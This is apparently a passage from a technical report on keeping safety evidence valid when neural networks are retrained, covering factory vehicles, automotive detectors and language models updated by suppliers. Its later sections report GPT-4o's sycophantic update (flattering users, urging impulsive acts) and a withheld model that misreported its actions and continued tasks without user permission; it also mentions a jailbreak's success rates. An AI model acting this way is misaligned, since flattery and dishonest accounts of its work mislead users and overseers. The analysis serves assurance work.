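| Braking tests | The vehicle stops within 1 metre | brakes, floor |
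| Recordings of people | The network has reported every person in three consecutive images by the time the distance falls to 1.5 metres | network, people, lighting, frame rate |
| Recordings of empty aisles | The network never reports an obstacle in three consecutive images | network, lighting, frame rate |
| Training images | At least 2,000 for each lighting condition | data, lighting |
| Timing tests | The network answers within 50 milliseconds | network size, computer, frame rate |
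| Code review | The braking code matches its specification | braking code |

Cheng and colleagues turn a claim about false positives into a formula. In the invented case, that formula could be

for every image t: not (R(t) and R(t+1) and R(t+2)),

where R(t) is true if the network reports an obstacle in image t of an empty aisle. Whether a vehicle "rarely stops without reason" is a matter of judgement, but a program can check this formula on stored recordings.

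Suppose the factory adds a night shift and dims the lamps. A query for "lighting" returns both sets of recordings and the training images, and the engineers get the following list of work:

1. Record and label images under the dimmed lamps until there are at least 2,000.
2. Run the existing network on new recordings of people and empty aisles, and check both formulas.
3. If either formula fails, retrain the network with the new images.
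4. Query for "network", because retraining is a change too. Check both formulas again, this time on the daytime recordings as well.

The braking tests and the code review stay as they are. The fourth step is easy to forget because nothing about the day shift has changed, but it is necessary because the retrained network may miss people in daylight whom the old one detected. The second step is also necessary, because good results by day are weak evidence of performance at night. In vehicle tests, Hsu found that pedestrian detection differed significantly between day and night, and that the same vehicle could behave inconsistently as the light and the pedestrian's orientation changed.

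A new type of object causes a different problem. If the factory introduces low trolleys, the formula about people still holds on every recording, but the claim that the vehicle stops for obstacles has less support. To notice this, the engineers need a tag on the claim itself. They then have to write a new formula for trolleys.

Changing the frame rate, which Cheng and colleagues also discuss, can help one claim and harm another. If the invented vehicle gets a camera that takes 20 images per second, it collects three reports in half the time and brakes sooner for people. But a reflection that lasts 0.2 seconds now appears in about four images instead of two, so the vehicle brakes for it. The network and its error rate per image may be unchanged.

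### From the road to the training data

In *Automating Safety Argument Change Impact Analysis for Machine Learning Components*, Cârlan, Gauerhof and colleagues (2022) focus on the argument that a network's data are sufficient. Their method starts with a change in the input space, the range of situations the network has to handle. It traces the effect on the datasets and performance requirements, in both words and numbers, and recommends what to do. They built it into FASTEN, a modelling tool for safety engineers, and demonstrated it on a pedestrian detector for automated driving. The method is semi-automated, so engineers must still act on the recommendations.

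A dataset can cover a condition and still contain too few examples of it. Suppose a carmaker extends a pedestrian detector to night driving and has 200 night images for testing. If the detector misses the pedestrian in 7 per cent of them, the margin of error at 99 per cent confidence is almost 5 percentage points. With 2,000 images it would be about 1.5 points. A numerical analysis would show the team that it needs more night images, which a tag recording only that the test set contains some would not.

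A published safety case gives an idea of how much work retraining a detector creates. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes an emergency braking system for pedestrians that runs only in a simulator. A radar finds objects, and a network decides from the camera image whether each one is a pedestrian. The safety case follows AMLAS, a method from the University of York, and consists of 34 documents, datasets and other items. Judging by the AMLAS stage that produces each item, retraining on the same data replaces 10 of them, including the model, its test results and the arguments built on those results. Retraining on new data can affect up to eight more. The other 16, such as the system requirements and the description of the operating environment, should remain valid unless the team also changes the network's task or design.

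### A safety case built for retraining

Salay and Czarnecki, two of the researchers who reviewed ISO 26262 in 2017, later worked on a safety case that would need even fewer repairs. *The missing link* (Salay et al., 2021) addresses a gap in earlier safety cases, which is that tests of a network measure the share of images it gets right, while the vehicle's safety depends on how often it crashes. The paper uses arithmetic to connect the two.

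Salay and colleagues study an automated car that approaches a stopped car at up to 40 km/h. Its detector uses a laser scanner, but the same reasoning would apply to camera images. The detector processes 10 frames per second, and a comfortable stop takes about 55 frames. A tracking program keeps tracking the stopped car until the detector has missed it in nine consecutive frames, after which the automated car may stop braking. Using physics and simulation, Salay and colleagues found that a braking interruption of 0.48 seconds, or five frames, can be enough to cause a crash. The detector therefore has to miss the stopped car at least 14 times for a crash to occur. To be cautious, they count every approach with 14 or more misses as a crash, even if the misses are spread out.

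In ordinary scenes the detector missed the car ahead in 5.2 per cent of 1,479 test frames. Allowing for sampling error raises this to 6.7 per cent. If each frame is an independent trial with a miss rate of p, then

Pr(14 or more misses in 55 frames) = Σ C(55, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(55−k),

where k runs from 14 to 55 and C(55, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 55. For p = 0.067 the result is 0.0000115, or about 1 in 87,000 approaches.

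The same calculation for crowded scenes gives about 1 in 500, and the two together give about 1 in 10,000. Crowded scenes account for almost 90 per cent of the total, even though the detector's miss rate was slightly lower in them, at 4.5 per cent. This is because the test set had only 67 crowded frames, which makes the allowance for sampling error large. With one approach every 500 metres, the total corresponds to about one crash per 125 hours at 40 km/h. That rate would be unacceptable for a real car, but it is a deliberately pessimistic upper bound, and the calculation shows that the team should test more crowded scenes first.

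After retraining, the team runs the new detector on the same test frames and puts its miss rates into the formulas. Salay and colleagues argue that the claims depend on the task and hardly at all on which detector performs it. Only the numerical bounds at the bottom of the argument have to be measured again, and a program can recalculate the rest.

Under current practice, according to *Transfer Assurance*, engineers would have to carry out a full assessment and create a new safety case for every retrained model. The paper calls for an assurance process more proportionate to the size of the change. The arithmetic of Salay and colleagues would provide this if their claim about locality holds.

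### The same average with different misses

The claim holds only as long as the formula that connects the miss rate to the crash rate still fits the detector. Like Pai's calculation for the No Entry sign, the formula assumes that misses are independent. Suppose three detectors all miss the car ahead in 6.7 per cent of frames, but with different patterns:

| Pattern of misses | Approaches with 14 or more misses in 55 frames |
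|---|---|
| Every miss is independent | 1 in 87,000 |
| The detector misses 1 car in 200 in every frame; its other misses are independent | about 1 in 200 |
| The detector misses 6.7% of cars in every frame and never misses the others | 1 in 15 |

A test on separate frames gives the same miss rate for all three detectors. If retraining turned the first detector into the third, the bottom of the safety case would not change and the program would calculate the same crash rate as before, even though the true probability of a dangerous approach would be almost 6,000 times higher.

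Salay and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They consider it appropriate to treat misses as independent for typical cars, but expect that a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it. They suggest separate formulas for typical and unusual cars. A team would then have to check after each retraining which cars are unusual for the new detector, so updating the safety case would involve more than changing the numbers.

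Persistent misses probably matter more than this correction suggests. The tracking program loses a car only after the detector misses it nine times in a row. If misses were independent and occurred at a rate of 6.7 per cent, that would happen in only about one approach in 800 million, so nearly all of the danger would come from cars that the detector consistently fails to recognise. The average miss rate is a poor guide to how many such cars there are.

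A detector with a higher average miss rate can even be safer. If another detector missed 10 per cent of frames independently, about 1 approach in 1,200 would have 14 or more misses, compared with 1 in 200 in the table. Gauerhof (2024) says more generally, in *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving*, that a function with lower average performance might be safe if it meets the safety requirements.

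One remedy is to set a requirement for sequences of images. In the simulated emergency brake of Borg and colleagues, the network may miss at most 7 per cent of pedestrians within 50 metres. In 99 per cent of five-image sequences, it must also not miss any pedestrian within 80 metres more than once. Suppose each sequence shows one pedestrian, and the old network misses pedestrians in 3 per cent of images, independently. It then has at most one miss in 99.2 per cent of sequences and passes. A retrained network that misses 3 per cent of pedestrians in all five images, and always detects the rest, has the same average miss rate. It meets the 7 per cent limit but fails the sequence requirement, because only 97 per cent of its sequences have at most one miss.

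The upper claims can also depend on the detector in less obvious ways. Salay and colleagues mention a car that avoids busy roads because its detector performs poorly there. If a better detector led the developers to remove that restriction, the car would encounter some dangerous situations more often. A faster detector could also increase the risk. At 20 frames per second, nine missed frames last half as long. If the tracking program still stopped tracking an object after nine misses, 19 misses in 110 frames would be enough for a crash. With the same miss rate of 6.7 per cent and independent misses, the probability would be about 11 times higher.

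Zheng and colleagues suggest that an updated component may need only local checks if it still meets its interface contract, the stated conditions on which other components rely. All three detectors in the table would meet a contract that covered only average accuracy. For the upper claims to hold after retraining, the contract also has to limit how often misses occur together, and the team has to measure this on sequences from each kind of situation.

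### A region in which every update keeps its accuracy

The methods so far examine a network after the team has changed it. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, instead calculate beforehand how far the parameters may move. They look for a region of parameter values, called a locally invariant domain, in which every network keeps a stated level of performance on the original task. In the version they tested, the region is a box with a lower and an upper limit for each parameter.

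A brake with two parameters shows how the proof works. Suppose it calculates a score of w·x + b from a camera signal x and brakes if the score is positive. With w = 2, b = −4 and x = 3, the score is 2 and the vehicle brakes. If w may lie anywhere between 1.8 and 2.2, and b between −4.3 and −3.7, the lowest possible score is 1.8 × 3 − 4.3 = 1.1, so every network with parameters in these ranges brakes for this signal. If w could fall to 1.4, the lowest score would be −0.1 and the guarantee would fail.

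For a full network, a program carries such lower and upper limits from layer to layer, a technique called interval bound propagation. The whole procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a performance limit for the original task, such as 90 per cent accuracy.
2. Search for a large box in which the worst-case accuracy stays above the limit. The program alternates between widening the intervals and adjusting a penalty for violating the limit.
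3. Calculate the worst-case accuracy of the finished box and save it as a certificate.
4. Retrain the network with any method and any data. If training moves a parameter outside its interval, reset it to the nearest allowed value.

In the two-parameter example, if new training data moved w to 2.5, the program would reset it to 2.2. The team does not have to repeat the old accuracy test after each update, because the certificate covers every network in the box.

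The certificate is computed on a finite set of examples, so the accuracy it guarantees must be lowered before it applies to new ones. With N independent examples and a permitted probability β that the guarantee is wrong, the reduction is √(ln(1/β)/(2N)). Suppose every network in the box classifies at least 960 of 1,000 test images correctly. At 95 per cent confidence (β = 0.05), the reduction is 3.9 percentage points, so the guaranteed accuracy on new images of the same kind is 92.1 per cent. The calculation is valid only if the team didn't use those 1,000 images to choose the box.

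Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, small photographs and text. In the digit tests, a small network learned five pairs of digits in turn, while the box protected what it had already learned. Its accuracy was competitive with established methods for preventing forgetting, which offer no guarantee. In the photograph tests, they retrained only the last part of the network. For text, they trained a single layer on the numerical representations that large language models produce, to recognise hate speech or judge the mood of a review, and then updated that layer on other datasets or languages. The guarantees were meaningful. Performance on the new data was sometimes slightly worse than with ordinary updates and sometimes as good or better.

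The extra computing time was moderate. Learning two digit tasks took 43 seconds on average, compared with 16 for ordinary training, and 13 of the 43 seconds were spent finding the box. The loss of flexibility can be more serious. In one set of digit tests, a plain box left the parameters so little room to change that the network reached only 20 per cent accuracy on its second task. When the researchers used a few examples from that task to choose which parameters could move, accuracy rose to 73 per cent. A carmaker that doesn't yet know what the next update is for would not have such examples.

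Interval limits also become looser as they pass through more layers. In a deep network, the early layers may barely be able to change, so the method suits small networks and final layers best. None of the tests involved a vehicle or an object detector.

The guarantee leaves out several things that a safety case for a brake would need. It does not cover the new task, so a network retrained for night driving could keep its daytime accuracy and still miss people at night. It is also open-loop and applies only to images like those in the original test. The certificates concern average accuracy, so the errors they allow could all fall on consecutive images of the same person. The team could in principle protect a different property, such as the share of five-image sequences with at most one miss. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues leave the choice of property open, but their experiments use only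 accuracy.

### Updating confidence while the vehicle drives

Several methods from 2026 also use evidence from operation. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to attach indicators to claims and update the confidence in each while the system runs. Its example is a network that detects traffic cones at motorway construction sites.

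Herd and colleagues divide confidence into belief that the claim holds, disbelief, and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With r successes and s failures, belief is r/(r + s + 2), disbelief is s/(r + s + 2), and the rest is uncertainty. In tests before deployment, the network found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and very little uncertainty. They then add some uncertainty by hand, because the quality of the test data is not fully known.

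During driving, a monitor examines 10 frames at a time. A frame counts as a violation if the network misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. The researchers' rule adds the new evidence to the earlier counts and also moves belief to disbelief in proportion to the evidence of a violation, which is 3/12 if three of the 10 frames are violations. Confidence therefore falls at once and recovers slowly during periods without violations. If the rule only added the seven successes and three failures to the earlier counts, belief would fall from 0.956 to just 0.955, and a large test record would hide an immediate problem.

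In simulated drives, confidence in the claim dropped when the network missed several cones, probably because the cones hid one another. Such a drop is useful as a warning, for example to start an investigation or collect more training data. The confidence value is no longer an estimate of how often the network succeeds, because the rule deliberately gives violations extra weight.

The method also requires a record of which cones the network missed. The simulator supplies the correct answer for every frame, but a monitor in a car on the road would need another sensor or later labelling by people. Herd and colleagues also assume that consecutive groups of frames are independent, although these groups often show the same cones. They plan to relax that assumption.

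A single average can mislead when a network's performance depends strongly on the situation, so *CUBICS* (2026) estimates failure behaviour separately for each situation and weights the results by how often each occurs. The evidence can come from shadow mode, in which a network runs in the vehicle without controlling it. If a retrained detector improves by day and gets worse at night, separate estimates can reveal this even when the average stays the same. As with operating history, though, much of this evidence no longer applies after retraining.

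### Dependencies that nobody recorded

All of these methods find only dependencies that someone has recorded. Suppose nearly everyone in the factory's training images wears an orange vest, and the network has learned to rely on the colour. No engineer thought to add a "clothing" tag, so if the company switches to blue vests, a query for that tag returns nothing, just as it would for a harmless change. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their example argument has gaps.

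Salay and colleagues include a separate term for dangerous situations the team has not listed. They suggest estimating it from an NHTSA catalogue of situations that covers 99.4 per cent of reported crashes of cars and other light vehicles. But those crashes involved human drivers, and an automated car may crash in situations that people handle easily. The certificate for safe updates likewise covers only the property the team specified, and run-time monitoring can lower confidence only in claims that have an indicator.

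Retraining produces no documentation of the changes that could directly support verification (Terrosi and colleagues, *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, 2022), which makes missing links harder to notice. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) calls for timestamps on evidence, automatic links to earlier versions and tests that compare the new version with the old. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) proposes developing the argument together with the vehicle and maintaining it after release. These practices keep known links up to date, but someone still has to find the missing ones.

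A team can look for missing links by occasionally repeating tests that the query marked as unaffected. If the factory vehicle fails to stop for a person in a blue vest, the engineers have found both a fault in the network and a missing tag in the safety case. They must then check which earlier "no-impact" decisions relied on that tag being absent.

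## Language models updated underneath the products that use them

The factory's engineers know when they have retrained their network, but a company that builds a product on a large language model, a network trained to continue text, often doesn't know when that model has changed. Its program sends text and the name of a model over the internet to a supplier such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and gets text back. The supplier can change which model that name refers to while the company's code, tests and version number stay the same.

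### What a version number fixes

Suppose a gas company uses a language model to sort customer emails. The company instructs the model to answer "urgent" if the customer reports a smell of gas and "routine" if not. A few lines of ordinary code then forward the urgent emails to the emergency team.

The same program uses a conventional software library to read attachments. The engineers "pin" the library by recording its exact version, often with a checksum, and the installer rejects any other file. The company stores a copy on its own servers, which keeps working even if the library's author abandons the project. The company's test results therefore apply to the library code it is running.

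A model's name gives a weaker guarantee. Some names are aliases, which the supplier points at whichever version is current. Others identify a snapshot, a dated version that the supplier undertakes not to retrain. The customer can't check this with a checksum, because the supplier never hands over the parameters. A snapshot also fixes only part of what determines an answer:

| Layer | Examples | Does a snapshot fix it? |
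|---|---|---|
| Parameters | The numbers that training produced | Yes |
| Serving system | The chips and software that run the network, choose each word and route requests | No |
| Product settings | Hidden instructions (the "system prompt"), the amount of reasoning, how much of the conversation the model receives | Only if the customer controls them |

Since 2025, suppliers have published accounts of harmful changes at all three layers.

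### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model that people used through its chatbot, ChatGPT. The model's name did not change. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

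To train such an update, OpenAI first fine-tunes the model on examples of good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers test many small adjustments separately, then combine them into one model. The adjustments in the April update included changes to the use of feedback, memory and recent data. One of them added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

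OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a user describes a reckless investment, and the main signal scores an honest answer 3 points above a flattering one. The new feedback signal favours flattery by 2 points, and another change favours it by 2 more. The honest answer still scores a point higher with either change alone, but the flattering answer scores a point higher with both. The FAA's assessment of changes to the 737 MAX had the same weakness of judging changes separately.

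The combined model then went through these checks:

| Check before release | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No failure reported |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Thumbs up or down, preferences between answers, usage patterns | Users seemed to like the model |
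| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model comes across in conversation | Some felt it was "slightly off" |

OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy, but none of the release evaluations measured it. In safety-case terms, OpenAI had a requirement but no evidence that the model met it. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not yet made that work part of the release process. The expert testers had not been told to look for sycophancy either, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

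OpenAI released the model because users responded well to it in an A/B test, despite the unease of a few experts, and later called this the wrong decision. The test was probably weaker evidence than it looked, because it was not independent of the training. The update rewarded answers that users approve of, and the test largely measured whether users approved, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would be likely to pass.

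Approval of a single answer is also an open-loop measure. A user can give a thumbs-up to a reply that encourages a bad idea and be harmed by it a week later. OpenAI similarly wrote in its first account that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

OpenAI corrected the problem quickly. It had begun the release on Thursday and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It was harder for users to work out what was happening because OpenAI, expecting the update to be subtle, had not actively announced it and had put too little in the release notes.

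OpenAI writes that people had also begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen much less a year earlier. Evidence that a model is a good assistant for coding and homework doesn't support a claim that it is safe to confide in, and this would have been a problem even if OpenAI had never updated the model.

### New release checks and a release that failed them

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat issues such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is a proxy measurement or a tester's judgement. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the release process. It planned to let volunteers try some models early in an optional "alpha" phase, and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

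In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behaviour (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), which relies on the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model was less lazy than its predecessors but had got worse in two respects. It wasn't always honest about which actions it had taken, and it continued with tasks without asking the user's permission. In May 2025 OpenAI had described its tests for deception as mostly a way of tracking progress, so the decision to hold back the model looks like a change of practice.

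The new checks might not catch a problem nobody is looking for. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly used metaphors about goblins and gremlins. No evaluation score fell and no training metric jumped, and the metaphors spread over several generations of models before they became hard to miss. They were harmless, but OpenAI gives much the same explanation for them as for the sycophancy, which is that many small incentives shape a model's behaviour.

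### GPT-4 and the prime numbers, 2023

The question of whether a model can get worse while keeping the same name first attracted wide attention in 2023. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5. In the original version of the study, they asked the models whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reports that GPT-4 answered 97.6 per cent correctly in March and 2.4 per cent in June.

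All 500 numbers in the original test were prime. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, repeated the test with 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". When the models wrote out any steps, they listed the possible divisors but didn't try them. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the model's behaviour had changed, not its abilities. A model acquires its abilities in pre-training, which takes months and which the supplier does not repeat. The fine-tuning that follows is cheaper and can alter the model's behaviour every few weeks.

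Chen and colleagues then revised the study to use 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent. Always giving the same answer would score 50 per cent, so the June result fits Narayanan and Kapoor's reply well, but the March version did better than that. The two studies probably differ because they used different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a factor below 30, but roughly 95 per cent of the composites in the range Chen and colleagues sampled have one. The March version could evidently recognise many of these easier numbers.

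Even so, most of the fall does come from the June version no longer writing out its reasoning. The prompt told the model to reason step by step, and the March version wrote 638 characters on average, while the June version wrote about four. Without that instruction, the March version scored only 59.6 per cent.

Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that the distinction between habit and ability matters less to someone whose product has stopped working. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 for code and nothing else, 52 per cent of the March answers ran as delivered and passed their tests, but only 10 per cent of the June answers did. The June version had added formatting marks around the code. With those removed, its success rate was 70 per cent, so it had become better at programming, but software that ran its answers unedited would fail much more often. GPT-4 also followed an instruction to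 answer yes or no in square brackets 99.5 per cent of the time in March and 0.5 per cent in June. In the published example, the June version failed because it started the word with a capital letter.

The gas company could have the same fault. If its code forwards an email only when the model's answer is exactly "urgent", and an updated model writes "Urgent", the emergency team receives no emails, even though the model classified every gas leak correctly.

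The developer Simon Willison doubted that GPT-4 had got worse and thought people were noticing more of its flaws as the novelty wore off. But he objected to building on a platform that "changes in completely undocumented and mysterious ways every few months" (Willison, 2023).

### Unchanged parameters, worse answers

When users complained in April 2024 that Anthropic's Claude 3 had deteriorated, Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that tens of thousands of identical servers all loaded the same file, which never changed, and ran exactly the same software. He said he could not see where drift could happen (quoted in Willison, 2024).

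For 2024 that may have been correct. In August and September 2025, however, three faults in Anthropic's serving system made Claude's answers worse although Anthropic had not retrained the models. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes them:

- **Wrong servers.** A routing error sent some requests to servers configured for a different context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 per cent of requests to the model Sonnet 4.
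- **Corrupted output.** A wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips caused errors as the models generated text. It affected two Opus models for four days and Sonnet 4 for nine.
- **Wrong choice of words.** A language model gives every possible next word or word fragment a probability, and the server picks from the most probable ones. To save time, Anthropic used an approximate method of finding them. A hidden fault in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chip, made this method go wrong, and the model Haiku 3.5 was affected for almost two weeks.

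Anthropic's incident notice *Model output quality* (2025) dates one fault in Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, internal checks didn't catch the problems right away, and many user reports helped the company identify them. Anthropic, quoted in Willison (2025), said its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

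Intermittent faults are hard to reproduce. Even in the worst hour, the routing error affected 16 per cent of requests to Sonnet 4. Each fault also produced different symptoms on different chips, so the complaints did not point to one cause.

Anthropic responded by making its evaluations more sensitive and running them in more places. The programmer Mike Hearn, quoted by InfoQ, was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which check a small piece of code against known answers. His criticism is a good one, because the software that serves the model is hand-written and finding the most probable words in a list has a correct answer. Engineers can therefore compare the approximate method with an exact one on millions of lists. These tests provide stronger evidence that this code works than any score on a set of questions.

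### Claude Code in spring 2026

A second account from Anthropic, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, covers three changes made between March and April 2026 to the settings of the programming assistant Claude Code and two related products. The changes did not affect customers who called the models directly.

| Change | Intended benefit | What went wrong | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|
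| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | Shorter waits | Users found the assistant less intelligent | 4 March to 7 April |
| Old reasoning deleted once after an hour's pause | Lower cost of resuming work | A bug deleted it on every later turn, so the assistant seemed forgetful | 26 March to 10 April |
| Instruction to keep messages short | Less wordy answers | Coding quality fell | 16 to 20 April |

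The deletion bug got past human and automated code reviews, unit tests, tests of the whole system and trials by staff. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and an unrelated change to the display suppressed it in most of the sessions where Anthropic tried to reproduce it.

The instruction to be brief passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic then removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3 per cent drop for two models. Its engineers could run that test only because the instruction was a line of English they could delete. They could not have done the same with a behaviour spread over billions of parameters. Anthropic now promises to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes the system prompt, to release changes gradually if they could reduce intelligence, and to have more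 staff use the exact version that customers have.

People can easily mistake a system prompt, or a data file that a model reads, for mere configuration. A faulty data file of this kind caused an outage at Cloudflare in November 2025.

### Negative flips

Average scores can hide a harmful update even when the tests cover the right subject. Suppose the gas company has 1,000 stored emails with known answers. The old model gets 900 right and the new one 930, but 40 of the emails that the old model handled correctly now fail:

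| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Old model wrong | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

The 40 cases are negative flips. The negative flip rate is their share of all cases, here 4 per cent. The new model also corrects 70 of the old model's errors, a positive flip rate of 7 per cent. The difference between the two rates is the 3-point gain in accuracy. The new model makes 70 errors in total, more than half of which the old model did not make.

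New errors can do more harm than old ones. If the old model often misread emails with photographs, the staff have probably learned to check those by hand, but nobody is checking the 40 emails that the old model read correctly and the new one misreads. The new errors may also be more serious. If most of the 70 corrections concern billing questions and five of the 40 new errors are reports of a gas leak, the new model is more dangerous even though it is more accurate.

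Data from the study by Chen and colleagues put limits on a real negative flip rate. GPT-4's accuracy on questions from the US medical licensing exam fell from 86.6 to 82.4 per cent, and 12.2 per cent of its answers changed. Negative flips must exceed positive ones by 4.2 percentage points, and the two together can't exceed 12.2 per cent, so the negative flip rate was between 4.2 and 8.2 per cent. At the upper end, the June version would have corrected 4 per cent of the answers and given wrong answers to 8.2 per cent of the questions that the earlier version had answered correctly, both as shares of the whole exam set.

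### Training a model to keep its old successes

Negative flips occur even without new data. Two networks trained on the same examples from different random starting values make somewhat different mistakes, so retraining fixes some errors and introduces others. Developers can reduce the number of new errors by using the old model's answers in training.

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2021) proposed such a method for image recognition in *Positive-Congruent Training*. The new network minimises

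error on the correct answers + λ · Σ w(x) · D(x),

where D(x) measures how far its output for example x is from the old network's, and w(x) is larger if the old network got x right. The number λ sets how much the second part matters. With a high λ, the new network keeps more of the old successes but has less freedom to improve. If w(x) were the same for every example, it would also learn to copy the old mistakes.

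Another method is to train several networks and average their outputs. The random parts of the networks' errors tend to cancel out, so two such averages differ less than two single networks do. But running eight networks takes about eight times as much computation for every answer. *ELODI*, by Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2022), avoids most of that computation by training a single network to imitate the average, although the developers still have to train the group first.

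Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) tested a related approach for language models in *MUSCLE*. When a supplier replaces a base model, a developer who had adapted the old one to a task has to adapt the new one too, and some answers flip. The researchers trained a small set of extra parameters to keep the new model compatible with the old, which removed up to 40 per cent of the negative flips when Meta's Llama 2 replaced Llama 1. A reduction of that size would leave the gas company with 24 flips instead of 40, but the method does not ensure that the 16 it prevents include the ones involving gas leaks.

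All these methods need access to both models during training, so a customer who only sends text to a supplier can't use them. The supplier can, but it can protect only the cases it knows about, which may not include the customer's emails.

### Fixed versions and their retirement

The gas company can ask for a snapshot instead of an alias, so that it decides when to move to a new version. This would have prevented the trouble with "Urgent", but it would not protect against faults in the serving system.

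Snapshots also expire. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, OpenAI kept them for only a few months in 2023 and then required developers to switch to a newer model. A company using a snapshot therefore has time to test a successor but can't keep the old model and its evidence indefinitely. The closest equivalent to a pinned library is a model with downloadable parameters, which the company can store, verify with a checksum and run on its own servers for as long as it likes, though it then has to maintain the serving software itself.

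Staying with an old version can also make a product less safe. Chen and colleagues tried a well-known jailbreak, a prompt meant to make a model answer questions it should refuse. The March version of GPT-4 directly answered 78 per cent of the questions, and the June version 31 per cent. A developer who stayed with the March version to keep its code format would also have kept its weaker defence against this jailbreak.

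### Regression suites and random variation

A regression suite is a set of test cases that engineers run on every new version to find what has stopped working. With conventional software, a test that passed yesterday and fails today usually means something has changed. Language models often generate text partly at random, so an unchanged model can pass a test and then fail it.

The effect can be as large as the one the company wants to measure. Suppose a model answers each of the 1,000 emails correctly 95 per cent of the time. If the company runs the suite twice with no update in between, the chance that a given email passes the first time and fails the second is 0.95 × 0.05, or 4.75 per cent. The company would count about 48 negative flips, more than the 40 in the example.

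To separate real flips from chance, the company can first run the old version twice on the same inputs and count how often the results differ. When Chen and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5 on an opinion survey, 2.8 per cent of answers differed between two runs of the March version and 7.0 per cent between two runs of the June version. Between the March and June versions, 27 per cent differed, far more than chance would explain. The company can then run the 40 suspicious emails 20 times on each version, which takes 1,600 requests. An email that passes 19 times out of 20 on the old version and 6 times on the new one is a real flip.

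Detecting small declines requires much larger tests. If a suite has 500 tasks and a model has an 80 per cent chance of completing each one, the scores from two runs of the same model will differ by more than 3 percentage points about a quarter of the time. A drop like the one Anthropic found in its wider evaluations could easily be mistaken for noise in a suite of that size.

### Staged release

In a staged release, the company gives the new version a small share of the work and increases that share if nothing goes wrong. This limits the damage from a bad update but is slow to reveal rare failures. Suppose four customers a day report a gas leak and the new model handles 5 per cent of emails. It will receive about one such report every five days. If it misses a tenth of them, the first miss will come after about 50 days on average.

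Running the new version in shadow mode on every email is much faster. The company would see a missed report every two and a half days on average, but it would have to pay for two models. The method suits a task where each email gets one answer. Recorded conversations, like stored video of driving, don't show what would have happened next with the new model. That matters for sycophancy because part of the harm comes from what users do after the model encourages them.

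How well a staged release works also depends on what the company measures. OpenAI's A/B test was in effect a small first stage, and its results favoured release.

### Cases that nobody put in the suite

The gas company's test suite can fail in the same way as OpenAI's evaluations. Suppose it contains 30 reports of gas leaks, all in plain English, and the new model passes all 30. By the 3/n rule, the model could still miss up to about 10 per cent of such reports. The company also learns very little from the result about how the model would handle a customer who writes in Polish, or one who mentions a smell of rotten eggs in the last line of a billing complaint.

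More cases help only if they differ from the ones the company already has. Complaints are a good source, since users noticed the faults in Claude in 2025 before Anthropic's evaluations detected them. In 2026, Anthropic said that specific, reproducible examples from users had made it possible to find the problems. The gas company could also have staff read a sample of the new model's answers without a checklist, which was the only check that gave any warning at OpenAI, and treat their unease as a reason to delay the release.

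## Safety evidence for a base model after someone else fine-tunes it

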